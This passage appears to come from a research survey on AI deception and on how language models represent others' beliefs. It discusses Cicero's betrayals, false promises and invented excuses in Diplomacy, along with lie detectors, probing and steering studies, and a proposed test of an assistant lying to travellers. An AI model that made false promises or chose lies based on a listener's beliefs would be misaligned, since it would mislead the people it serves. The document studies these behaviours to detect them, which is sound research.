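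Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany that they would invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

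In December 2022, Meta's researchers wrote on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero doesn't always keep its promises because it may change its planned moves, but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its alliance with England only after planning with Germany to betray England.

The order of the messages is strong evidence that something went wrong, but not that Cicero's planner intended the betrayal when it wrote to England. There are at least three other possible explanations:

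- The dialogue model may have departed from the intent, and the correspondence filter may have missed it.
- An intent is a list of definite orders, so it can't represent a promise to defend England *if* someone invades. The dialogue model may have added the condition with no plan behind it.
- For these fast games, Meta ran a separate machine for each conversation. Incoming messages interrupted a machine only if they came from its own recipient. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting messages could be slightly out of date with respect to other conversations, so the promise to England may have rested on a plan from before the latest exchange with Germany.

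England was misled in any of these cases, which may satisfy Park and colleagues' definition. But the definition also depends on whether the false belief was a means to an end, and we can't tell that from the transcript. Cicero's value filter comes closest to using false beliefs this way, because it makes false promises more likely to be sent when they are useful. Lewis's "never" depends heavily on the word "intentionally", since Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

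The girlfriend excuse was plainly false, but it had nothing to do with intents, which contain only orders. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The explanation to Russia, however, could be checked against Cicero's predictions. It was false if Cicero had given a Russian attack a low probability just before its own attack, and accurate if the probability was high, even if the dialogue model was only imitating the excuses people make.

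### How a promise can change the plan

Cicero recalculates its plan after sending messages as well as after receiving them, so making a promise can give it a reason to break that promise. Suppose the speaker can either keep its promise to the neighbour or betray the neighbour. Keeping the promise is worth 0.6 if the neighbour supports the speaker and 0.2 if the neighbour attacks, as before. Betrayal is worth 0.65 if the neighbour supports the speaker, because the neighbour's units are busy elsewhere, but only 0.1 if the neighbour attacks.

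| Speaker's action | Expected score before the promise (0.59 chance of support) | Expected score after it (0.85 chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Betray the neighbour | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Before Cicero sends the message, keeping the promise is the better plan, so the promise matches its intent. Afterwards, the chance of support is above two-thirds, which makes betrayal the better plan. Cicero slightly prefers actions that fit its conversations, but this preference is too weak to outweigh the gain from betrayal unless people almost never betray a neighbour in that position.

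This example is simplified. In the full calculation, the neighbour's predicted policy takes some account of possible betrayal, which would weaken the effect, and it is not known how often such reversals happened in real games. But the example shows that "Cicero changed its mind" could be true and still be a poor defence of a broken promise. If the value filter scored the promise, Cicero had calculated the 0.85 before sending it. It could have used that figure to check whether it would still plan to keep the promise afterwards, but the filter only checks how well the current plan would do.

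### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero broke its word. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they were facing a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers trained a parser to extract proposed moves from messages, and used two definitions:

- **Broken commitment:** a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and the move is not in their final orders.
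- **Persuasion:** a player suggests a move to someone who had not planned it before the negotiation, and the move is in that person's final orders.

Under the first definition, a player who changes plans without telling anyone has broken a commitment, even if the promise was sincere. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief. They also asked the human players to mark each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

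| | Cicero to humans | Humans to Cicero | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient took for lies | 14.4% | not applicable | 7.1% |

On these figures, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often. Their suspicions are weak evidence, because only five of the 2,276 messages between humans were lies that the recipient recognised. The broken-commitment figures are uncertain too, because only about half of the messages the detector flagged were real cases, and it missed 29% of the cases experts found. They are also percentages of all messages, not of promises, so they don't show how likely Cicero was to keep a promise.

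Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He called Cicero's messages over the course of a game "garbage" and said they don't reflect what it is doing. That is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments in his own study, or with the 93% of messages that Meta's experts found consistent with the plan. His description may better fit messages about alliances and the longer term, which neither figure measures well.

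### What a log of Cicero's predictions would show

The human players' labels record what the speaker meant at the time, which Cicero's transcripts do not. In one game, a person playing France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. If the label was sincere, France changed plans later. For Cicero, the intent behind each message could serve as the label, and comparing it with the final orders would distinguish lies from later changes of plan, which look identical in a transcript.

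| Cicero's intent when it sent the promise | Its final orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the promise | Break the promise | The promise was false when Cicero made it |
| Matches the promise | Break the promise | Cicero revised its plan later |
| Covers the promised turn only through the imitation model | Break the promise | Cicero never had a plan to keep it |

If a promise was false from the start, the other candidate messages and their scores would show whether Cicero had an honest alternative and whether the value filter discarded it. A single false promise could be a random error by the dialogue model. But if false promises were unusually common among the messages that most increased the recipient's predicted cooperation, Cicero was systematically producing false beliefs that helped it.

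If the plan changed later, the log would show when it changed and what happened just before. An unexpected message from a third player would support the developers' account. If the only new event was Cicero's own promise, the reversal would look more like the one in the worked example. The log would also show whether Cicero kept writing to the other player after the change without correcting the promise.

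Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Cicero's intents with its promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues came closest. They logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents, but used them to measure persuasion, by checking whether other players had changed Cicero's plans. Their log may also be too sparse for the comparison, since Cicero sent 20,270 messages in those games, nearly eight for every logged intent. Meta released the code, so researchers could also replay old conversations and recompute the intents. The results would only be approximate, because the planner relies on random sampling and the live system sometimes reused old intents.

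### Using Cicero's value function to detect deceptive offers

Cicero's estimates of what each outcome is worth can also help to detect lies by other players. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose that player j proposes that player i play â_i, and promises to play â_j in return. Without the proposal, i would play a_i, and j may secretly be planning a_j. CTRL-D uses Cicero's value function u to calculate three numbers:

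bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

The bait is what i would gain by accepting if j is honest. The switch is what i would lose if j breaks the promise, and the edge is what a treacherous j would gain from i's acceptance. In one example, Austria asks Italy to help defend Serbia but could use the opportunity to attack Trieste. The bait is 0.054, the switch 0.102 and the edge 0.011. A small neural network takes these three numbers, along with a representation of the message from the language model BERT, and estimates the probability that the message is deceptive.

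The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies (95% precision), and missed the other 61 lies (23.8% recall). The human recipients caught 20.3% of the lies, and 25.2% of the messages they flagged were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, caught 55% of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. On a larger set of games without lie labels, human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of CTRL-D's flags.

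Most of the lies CTRL-D missed contained no explicit proposal, so it had no moves to evaluate. On only the messages that did propose moves, recall rose to 0.413 and precision fell to 0.868. The main comparison doesn't include a version of CTRL-D that sees only the text, so it is unclear how much the three numbers improve detection beyond what the text alone allows.

CTRL-D's one false alarm in the first test was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The three numbers measure whether a speaker would profit from a lie, and an honest speaker may have the same opportunity. For a human speaker, a_j has to be a guess about what they might do instead. If the speaker were Cicero, an observer with access to its intents could replace that guess with the action it was planning.

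## Finding the beliefs of story characters inside language models

Cicero's developers built a separate module for its predictions, so an observer knows where to look. With an ordinary language model, researchers must first find out whether the activations contain anyone's beliefs. They have mostly studied this with characters in short stories, because the writer decides what each character sees. Researchers therefore know what each character should believe, and can use this to label the examples that train a probe.

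### What a character believes and what is true

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was among the first papers to look for the beliefs of story characters inside language models. Its stories come from BigToM, a collection of false-belief tests. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a milk pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the milk to the end of each version and gave each combination of story and statement two labels.

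| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True in fact? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

They ran these texts through two small chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and trained probes on the attention heads. The attention part of each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel, each moving its own selection of information between word fragments. Each probe predicted one of the two labels from a single head's output at the last fragment of the text.

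Probes on many of Mistral's heads could detect whether the statement was true, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. Probes for what the character believed scored about 50%, or chance, on most heads. They did better on a group of heads in the middle layers, where the best averaged 78.3%.

The second figure is more impressive than it looks. As the table shows, Noor believes half of the statements whether or not she sees the swap, and half whether they are true or false. Predicting her beliefs therefore requires combining what she saw with what is true: if she saw the swap, her beliefs match the facts, and otherwise they are the reverse. A linear probe can't combine the two this way, so the model must have done at least some of the combining already. For the same reason, a text baseline, which sees only the wording, should score about 50% if it just adds up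 evidence from individual words.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish all four rows of the table at once. The best probe scored 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first and third columns are enough to identify the row. A head could support this probe by encoding whether the statement is true and whether the story contains the words "does not see", without representing Noor's belief.

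To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues steered 16 attention heads at a time while the model answered multiple-choice questions about what characters believed. The table gives the proportion of correct answers. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and steering direction | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both right |
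|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, away from "it is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

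The direction from the four-way probe doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs. The direction from the probe for the character's belief had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger representation of the facts may have overpowered it.

After steering, DeepSeek did better when the character missed the change and worse when the character saw it, so it got both versions right hardly more often than before. This looks like a change of bias, because pushing every answer towards the original state of affairs would have much the same effect. Mistral did improve at telling the two versions apart, but some of its gain came from a change in the format of its answers. In one story, a teacher called Cheng doesn't notice that a power cut has turned off his projector. Before steering, Mistral picked the letter for "turned off" but wrote next to it that Cheng believes the projector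 is ready to use, which is correct. After steering, it stated the same belief without a letter, and this counted as correct. At least two more of the 33 answers that steering corrected were of this kind.

However, the direction worked on more than one set of stories. Used without changes on ToMi, a test with quite different wording, it raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. General knowledge scores stayed the same.

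The label for the fact probe records only what is true in the story. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model itself believes this, the way an assistant might have its own view about which gate a train leaves from. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the probe as reading the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the models can appreciate that someone else's belief differs from theirs.

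### Size, training and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing with twelve models from two families, Pythia and Llama-2. They probed each layer's full activations instead of single heads. Even with the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters, the probes identified what was true with 95% accuracy. The character's belief was again harder to decode, and accuracy on it depended on the model's size. The probes reached about 80% with Llama-2-13B but only about 60% with Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text.

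Fine-tuning to follow instructions helped the smaller models most. Accuracy rose by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but barely changed for Llama-2-70B. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to read the internal representations of chat assistants, since they have all had such training. The two model families should be compared with caution, however. Pythia's training data are public, so Bortoletto and colleagues could rule out that it had seen the test stories. Llama-2 gave the best results, but it came out after BigToM and may have seen the stories in training.

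A probe on a large model has thousands of adjustable weights and could memorise a small dataset, so Bortoletto and colleagues ran two control tasks. In the first, they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that the original probes had not relied on spurious patterns. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including misleading cues, so a probe that relied on such a cue would also fall to chance. And if the shuffled probes were tested on new stories, they would score about 50% however much they had memorised, because random labels have no connection to the content of a new story.

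The second control is more informative. Before training the probes, they compressed the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which the activations vary most. A probe with 100 inputs can memorise far less, but the probes trained on compressed activations generally kept most of their accuracy.

Then they changed the prompts in ways that leave the right answer alone:

- Ten random word fragments before the statement lowered the accuracy for the character's belief.
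- An irrelevant statement from another story lowered it in every model.
- A note that the statement refers to the end of the story was meant to help, but didn't.
- Telling the model outright what the character believed at the start raised the accuracy.

Accuracy on what was true stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. Accuracy on what the character believed was more fragile, and that is the part that matters for reading listener models. Real conversations also contain much more irrelevant text than ten random fragments.

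Finally, Bortoletto and colleagues steered the models without a probe. Their steering vector was the average difference in activations between a story with a correct completion and the same story with a wrong one. For Llama-2-70B, this takes 80 vectors, one per layer, while the method of Zhu and colleagues takes 5,120 probes. It also worked better. Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions of a story right 47% of the time without steering, 59% when steered with probes, and 91% when steered with average differences.

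Bortoletto and colleagues interpret their vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. It could also be partly a direction for giving right answers, since one of the two completions is right and the other is wrong. The model's score also rose, from 84% to 97%, even on stories where the character saw everything and the character's perspective therefore matches the facts.

### How a model looks up a belief

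A probe can show that a belief is present without showing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the intermediate steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote very simple stories such as this one:

*Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.*

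The model has to say what a character in the story believes a container holds. For example, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee. Bob has no belief about the cup unless the story adds that he can observe Carla's actions. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container.

The mechanism they found resembles a cloakroom. An attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to a coat and gives the other half to its owner, and later finds the coat by matching the numbers. In the model, one copy of a reference (the address) sits beside some stored information (the payload), and a second copy (the pointer) travels to a later place in the text. Attention does the matching. A head computes a query vector q from the current fragment's activations and a key vector k from each earlier fragment's, and draws information from each earlier fragment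 in proportion to

exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of these vectors. If the pointer in the query matches the address in the key, q · k is large, and the payload comes across. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model proceeds as follows:

1. **Numbering (layers 20 to 34).** The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second of each.
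2. **Binding (layers 33 to 38).** The numbers of each character and object move to the drink that goes with them. The activations at "coffee" now contain an address, "character 2, object 2", and a payload, "drink 2".
3. **First lookback (around layer 34).** The question mentions Carla and the cup, so "character 2, object 2" arrives at the last fragment as a pointer. It matches the address at "coffee" and brings back "drink 2".
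4. **Second lookback (layers 52 to 56).** "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself and brings back the word "coffee".

If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the pointer is "character 1, object 2". That matches neither address, so the answer is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues tested this by running the model on one story, copying some of its activations into a run on another, and checking the answer. They chose pairs of stories so that each hypothesis about the copied activations predicted a different answer. For step 4, the original is the story above, whose answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", which is drink 1. They copied the activations at the last fragment from the second story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if those activations contain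 the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, and makes sense only if the copied activations represented "drink 1" and the model then looked up drink 1 in the original story.

Two more experiments test the matching. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the model's numbers for the characters and objects, the answer stayed the same. The two pieces of information that the model matches both come from those numbers, so both changed and still matched. When they repeated the swap but froze the activations at the drinks, only one piece changed, and the model answered with the other drink. Each of these experiments used 80 pairs.

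If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model uses another lookback. It forms a reference for this sentence in layers 10 to 23, and the question's tokens use that reference in layers 24 to 31 to look back at the sentence. Copying the sentence's activations from a story where Bob can see into one where he can't changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only up to layer 23. Copying the question's activations worked only after layer 31. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards, because the two copies of the reference then always came from the same story.

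Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the number of the character being watched. The model could then look up "character 2, object 2" for Bob and find coffee. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether this is right from stories with only two characters.

The intermediate steps complicate reading beliefs with a probe. For nearly twenty layers, the last fragment contains a record equivalent to "drink 2". Coffee may be drink 2 in one story and drink 1 in the next, so a probe for coffee would have no consistent signal to detect there.

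These stories don't test false beliefs, because nothing changes after a character has seen it, so a character either knows or doesn't. The prompt also gives the rules, including that people form beliefs only about what they do or observe. Prakash and colleagues tried fifteen models, and only three scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom. None of those three could reliably handle such sentences when a story had three characters.

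The model also showed signs of the same lookbacks on BigToM, a set of stories that includes false beliefs, but there it stored the information along quite different directions in its activations. A tool fitted to one set of stories might therefore fail on the other, even though the model solves both in the same way.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, later studied how language models handle a belief that conflicts with the facts. They used texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models they tested can complete both "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is" correctly. To find out how, they searched the activations for small sets of directions that would change the answer when swapped between two texts.

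Steele and colleagues found two components. One works like a slot that holds a colour. Swapping it changes the answer about what Anna thinks, but a slot found this way was also 89% to 95% as effective at changing answers about the real colour. So the slot contains "blue" or "red" without marking it as a belief or a fact. The other component, which they call a router, is located at the question and selects whether the model reports the belief or the real colour. Swapping it turned a question about Anna's belief into one about reality, without bringing over the colour from the other text.

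The models used the same slot for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs they had to infer from what Anna saw. In models without instruction tuning, directions found with one kind of belief controlled the other kind 74% to 97% as well as they controlled their own. Steele and colleagues got these results with three model families at around 7 billion parameters. They randomised the order of the sentences so that repeating the last colour would not work. However, the texts are all built from a few templates, and the answer is nearly always a colour.

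If this account is right, a probe that finds "Gate 12" in an assistant's activations may be detecting either the traveller's belief or the gate listed in the timetable. The distinction depends on the router, which is at the question.

These mechanisms may not be specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false beliefs with two other things that can go out of date: a photograph of an object that someone has since moved, and a list in Python. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, like a person who missed the change, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

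In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads handled texts about beliefs, photographs and code. Sahin and colleagues scored each of the 1,920 heads by how much the answer shifted when they swapped its output between texts. The scores for beliefs had a correlation of 0.90 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs. These shared heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detect that something no longer matches the world, and other heads in later layers then retrieve the old or the current answer. Sahin and colleagues could also steer answers about beliefs with a direction taken from the photograph texts, which worked slightly better than one taken from the belief texts.

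The overlap is not complete. On the code questions, the direction from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the direction from code, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether there is further processing specific to beliefs. Still, a monitor that used these heads to detect when the user is mistaken might also go off whenever a conversation turned to an old photograph or an outdated backup. It would need a way to distinguish a user's mistaken belief from an outdated record.

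It is also unclear how reliably models do this. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sclar and others searched for hard stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things. GPT-4o got 9% right on these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B got none right. Both models are old now, and people sometimes fail altered versions of the tests too. But Prakash and colleagues traced their sequence of lookbacks in a close relative of that Llama model, so the mechanism that explains success on easy stories may not be the one that operates on hard ones.

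The probing results extend to models that take video as input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 1,296 short videos for *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, showing two agents moving between three rooms on a grid, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, they found many attention heads from which a probe could tell right from wrong accounts of what an agent believed, and steering those heads improved the models' answers. The videos came with written descriptions of what each agent could perceive, so the results do not show that the models worked out from the video alone who saw what. The probes also learned to separate correct combinations of perspective and belief from incorrect ones, so it is hard to say how much they read the belief itself rather than whether the account was correct.

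### From a character to a listener

Prakash and colleagues say one reason for their research is to help detect deception and persuasion, which they argue are hard to identify from a model's outputs alone. The findings about Noor and Carla would help with this only if they also held for a person talking to the model.

Language models plausibly track a user's beliefs in the same way they track a story character's. A conversation reaches a model as text with each speaker's turns marked, so the model could treat the user as one more character. Numbering, matching and looking things up are useful for almost any text, so it would be odd for a model to use separate mechanisms for stories and chats. The direction that Zhu and colleagues took from BigToM also improved answers on ToMi. However, Prakash and colleagues found different directions even for two sets of written stories. The general method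 may well carry over to conversations even if any particular probe does not.

A larger difficulty is that the experimenters always raised the subject of the belief. Zhu, Bortoletto and Li and their colleagues ended each text with a statement for the model to consider, while the others asked a question. This prompting may cause the model to work out the belief. On the lookback account, the model doesn't combine the relevant details of the story until it is asked a question. Steele and colleagues likewise conclude that the model rereads the value when it needs it rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. A user rarely asks an assistant, "What do I believe about the gate?" A monitor could add such a question to a copy of the conversation, but as with GPT-3.5's guesses about the writers of dating profiles, the answer would not show that the model infers the same thing unasked.

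A real user's beliefs are also harder to determine than a character's. The story establishes what Noor saw, which leaves only one sensible answer about what she believes. A user may have skimmed an email, half remember it, or be pretending not to have read it. The right output is then a probability, like Cicero's 85% that England would leave the Channel, and it can't be checked unless someone asks the user. Much of the evidence about a user's beliefs also comes from the model's own messages. To mislead someone, an assistant has to predict what they will believe after its next sentence, as Cicero's value filter did for each candidate message. None of the story experiments requires a model to predict the effect of its own words.

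The model doesn't benefit from Noor's mistaken belief and can't correct it, so steering its representation of that belief changes only its answer to a question about the story. For a dialogue agent, we would want to know whether steering its representation of a person's belief changes what it tells that person.

The method of paired stories could be adapted to test whether an assistant uses what it infers about a user's beliefs. Suppose a station's timetable, which the assistant can read, shows that the 3:15 has moved from Gate 12 to Gate 10. In one conversation, the traveller has opened a notice of the change, and in the other they haven't. In both, they ask only how long they can stay in the café. A helpful assistant should mention the new gate if the traveller hasn't seen the notice. Just before the reply, researchers could apply a probe trained on stories, without adding any question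 about beliefs. They could then swap activations between the two conversations and see whether the warning appears or disappears. If it does, the model is using what it has inferred about the traveller.

A second version could give the assistant a reason to lie, such as an instruction to keep customers in the café as long as possible. It might then say that the train still leaves from Gate 12, which is just outside. If it told this lie only to travellers who had missed the notice, and swapping the activations made it tell the same lie to those who had read it, that would be good evidence that the assistant was choosing its lies based on its representation of the listener's beliefs.

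## Reading a user's age, gender and education from a chat model

Researchers rarely know what a real user believes, so the first user models they looked for were of traits that are easier to label. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Two years later, a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences did almost as well on the same conversations.

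### Role-played users and a dashboard

Conversations labelled with the user's traits were scarce, so Chen and colleagues generated several thousand for each trait by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or status. They ran these through Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model, and trained two sets of linear probes on its activations.

The reading probes used activations from the end of a sentence added after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". The control probes, used for steering, took activations from the end of the user's message, with nothing added. The reading probes scored 0.94 to 0.98 and the control probes 0.91 to 0.96. The control probes are probably the better guide to what the model infers without being asked, because the added sentence is in effect a question, and the story experiments suggest that a question can cause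 a model to work out the answer.

The dashboard shows the readings next to the chat and updates them during the conversation. Users can also override a reading, which steers the model towards the trait they choose. In a study with 19 people, the readings were right 78% of the time after six turns. The drop from over 94% is unsurprising, since real people asking for advice don't try to make their age obvious. The readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns. Participants liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

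Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open models. They steered the answers to 120 requests and found that steering had the same effect as stating the user's trait in the prompt. When they gradually raised the model's estimate of a user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested changed with it. They had to drop non-binary users from the data, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

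Both papers also report tests of the probes on comments by real Reddit users. In the 2024 paper, the reading probes were 85% accurate and the control probes 70%. The follow-up reports 89.5% accuracy for gender. These are the most impressive accuracy figures because the probes were trained only on role-played conversations.

### What the wording gives away

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) pointed out a problem with the role-played data in *Reading Between the Prompts*. A language model asked to play an elderly woman will draw on its stereotypes of elderly women, so the trait shows in what the simulated user talks about. A probe could then score well just by detecting those topics.

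Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not only reading the raw text, because accuracy rises from the early layers to the later ones, whereas the text is there from the start. But accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only carried telltale words forward, because the probes read only the last position, and the early layers have not yet moved much of the conversation there. *What gives you away* (2026), a blog post that applies similar probes to four newer models, traces this movement in a small Llama model. The effect of adding an emoji starts at the emoji and reaches the last position at around layer 16.

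Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the wording gives away. Garg's method places a probe's score between two reference points. Let T be the property the probe predicts, I the full input to the model, and O some simpler description of that input. For a numerical property,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the property varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, once O is known. The floor is 0 if O is no help in predicting T and 1 if O settles it. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the whole input. The normalised score is

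U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that does no better than the simple description gets 0, and one that recovers everything recoverable gets 1. Garg calls the denominator the headroom. For categories such as gender, accuracy replaces these variance-based scores.

The floor here is a text baseline. Garg counted the words, pairs of words and short runs of letters in each of the conversations that Chen and colleagues released, then trained a classifier on the counts. The classifier doesn't use a language model, so anything it learns about how older people write comes from the labelled conversations. Nobody can measure the ceiling for these data, so Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

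| Trait | Guessing | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | U | Control probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.93 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.43 |

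For gender, the rounded figures give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

and Garg's unrounded ones give 0.27. So the probe recovered about a quarter of what the word counts had missed. But the floor is itself an estimate. At the bottom of its interval, 0.89, U would be 0.45, and at the top, 0.94, it would be zero. For age the headroom is so small that the rounded figures give a U of 0 instead of 0.11. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores. Every reading probe lies within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor.

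A negative U means that the probe did worse than the word-count classifier. The model may still represent the user's education accurately, because the probe reads only one vector at one position, while the classifier can use every word of the conversation.

The role-played user's own messages contain the cues, since a classifier that saw only those messages scored 0.91 to 0.98. Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. It scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of whichever model wrote the conversation. That fits the results for age and status, where training on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations gave 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, it gave only 0.77, so switching sources lowered the score by just 0.01. Llama-2-Chat's conversations seem to reveal less about gender.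 They would therefore test a probe more fairly than the pooled data, because a probe could improve on the classifier by up to 23 points, but Garg has no separate probe score for them.

Garg shows that these accuracies do not establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, because a word counter, which has no model of anyone, gets nearly the same score. Llama-2-Chat may still have one. If a user keeps mentioning their grandchildren, a word counter and a system that actually estimates the user's age will both answer "older adult", so testing on these conversations can't distinguish the two.

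Some probes do clear this floor. Garg applied the same method to a well-known claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. A word-count classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.49, or chance, on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97 after the same change of subject, a U of 0.94. Results in other papers vary with the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reach 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection, where chance is 0.5, but only 0.83 on sentiment, where activations reach 0.97. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophancy beat the text baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08. A high probe score therefore means little without a baseline for the same dataset.

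### Does steering rescue the claim?

Steering is better evidence of a user model than accuracy. Adding the probes' weights to a chatbot's activations made it suggest more expensive items, which a word counter's weights could not do, so the probes must have found directions that the model can use. Garg's floor is not relevant to this result, and Garg says that the method doesn't test whether a model uses the information.

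Steering shows how a model responds once someone has put a trait into its activations, but not whether the model gets into the same state by itself after an ordinary question about flights. Any model that can use the sentence "I am a retired teacher" needs some way to represent it, and steering works like stating the trait, which suggests that Chen and colleagues located that representation. The 2025 follow-up tries to connect steering to real conversations with a causal mediation analysis. It uses probes to measure how the user's traits change the activations, and steering to measure how the activations change the reply. Combining these measurements is valid only if the steering is about as large as the change that a real conversation produces. Otherwise, steering may put the model in a state that no user would.

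The added vector may also do more than intended. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's judgements as it reads a story, reports that steering towards sadness also increases anger. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that steering harder towards a demographic group made the answers mention the group more and more, until they consisted only of its name. The steering seems to have pushed the model to mention a concept more than it changed the model's belief about the user.

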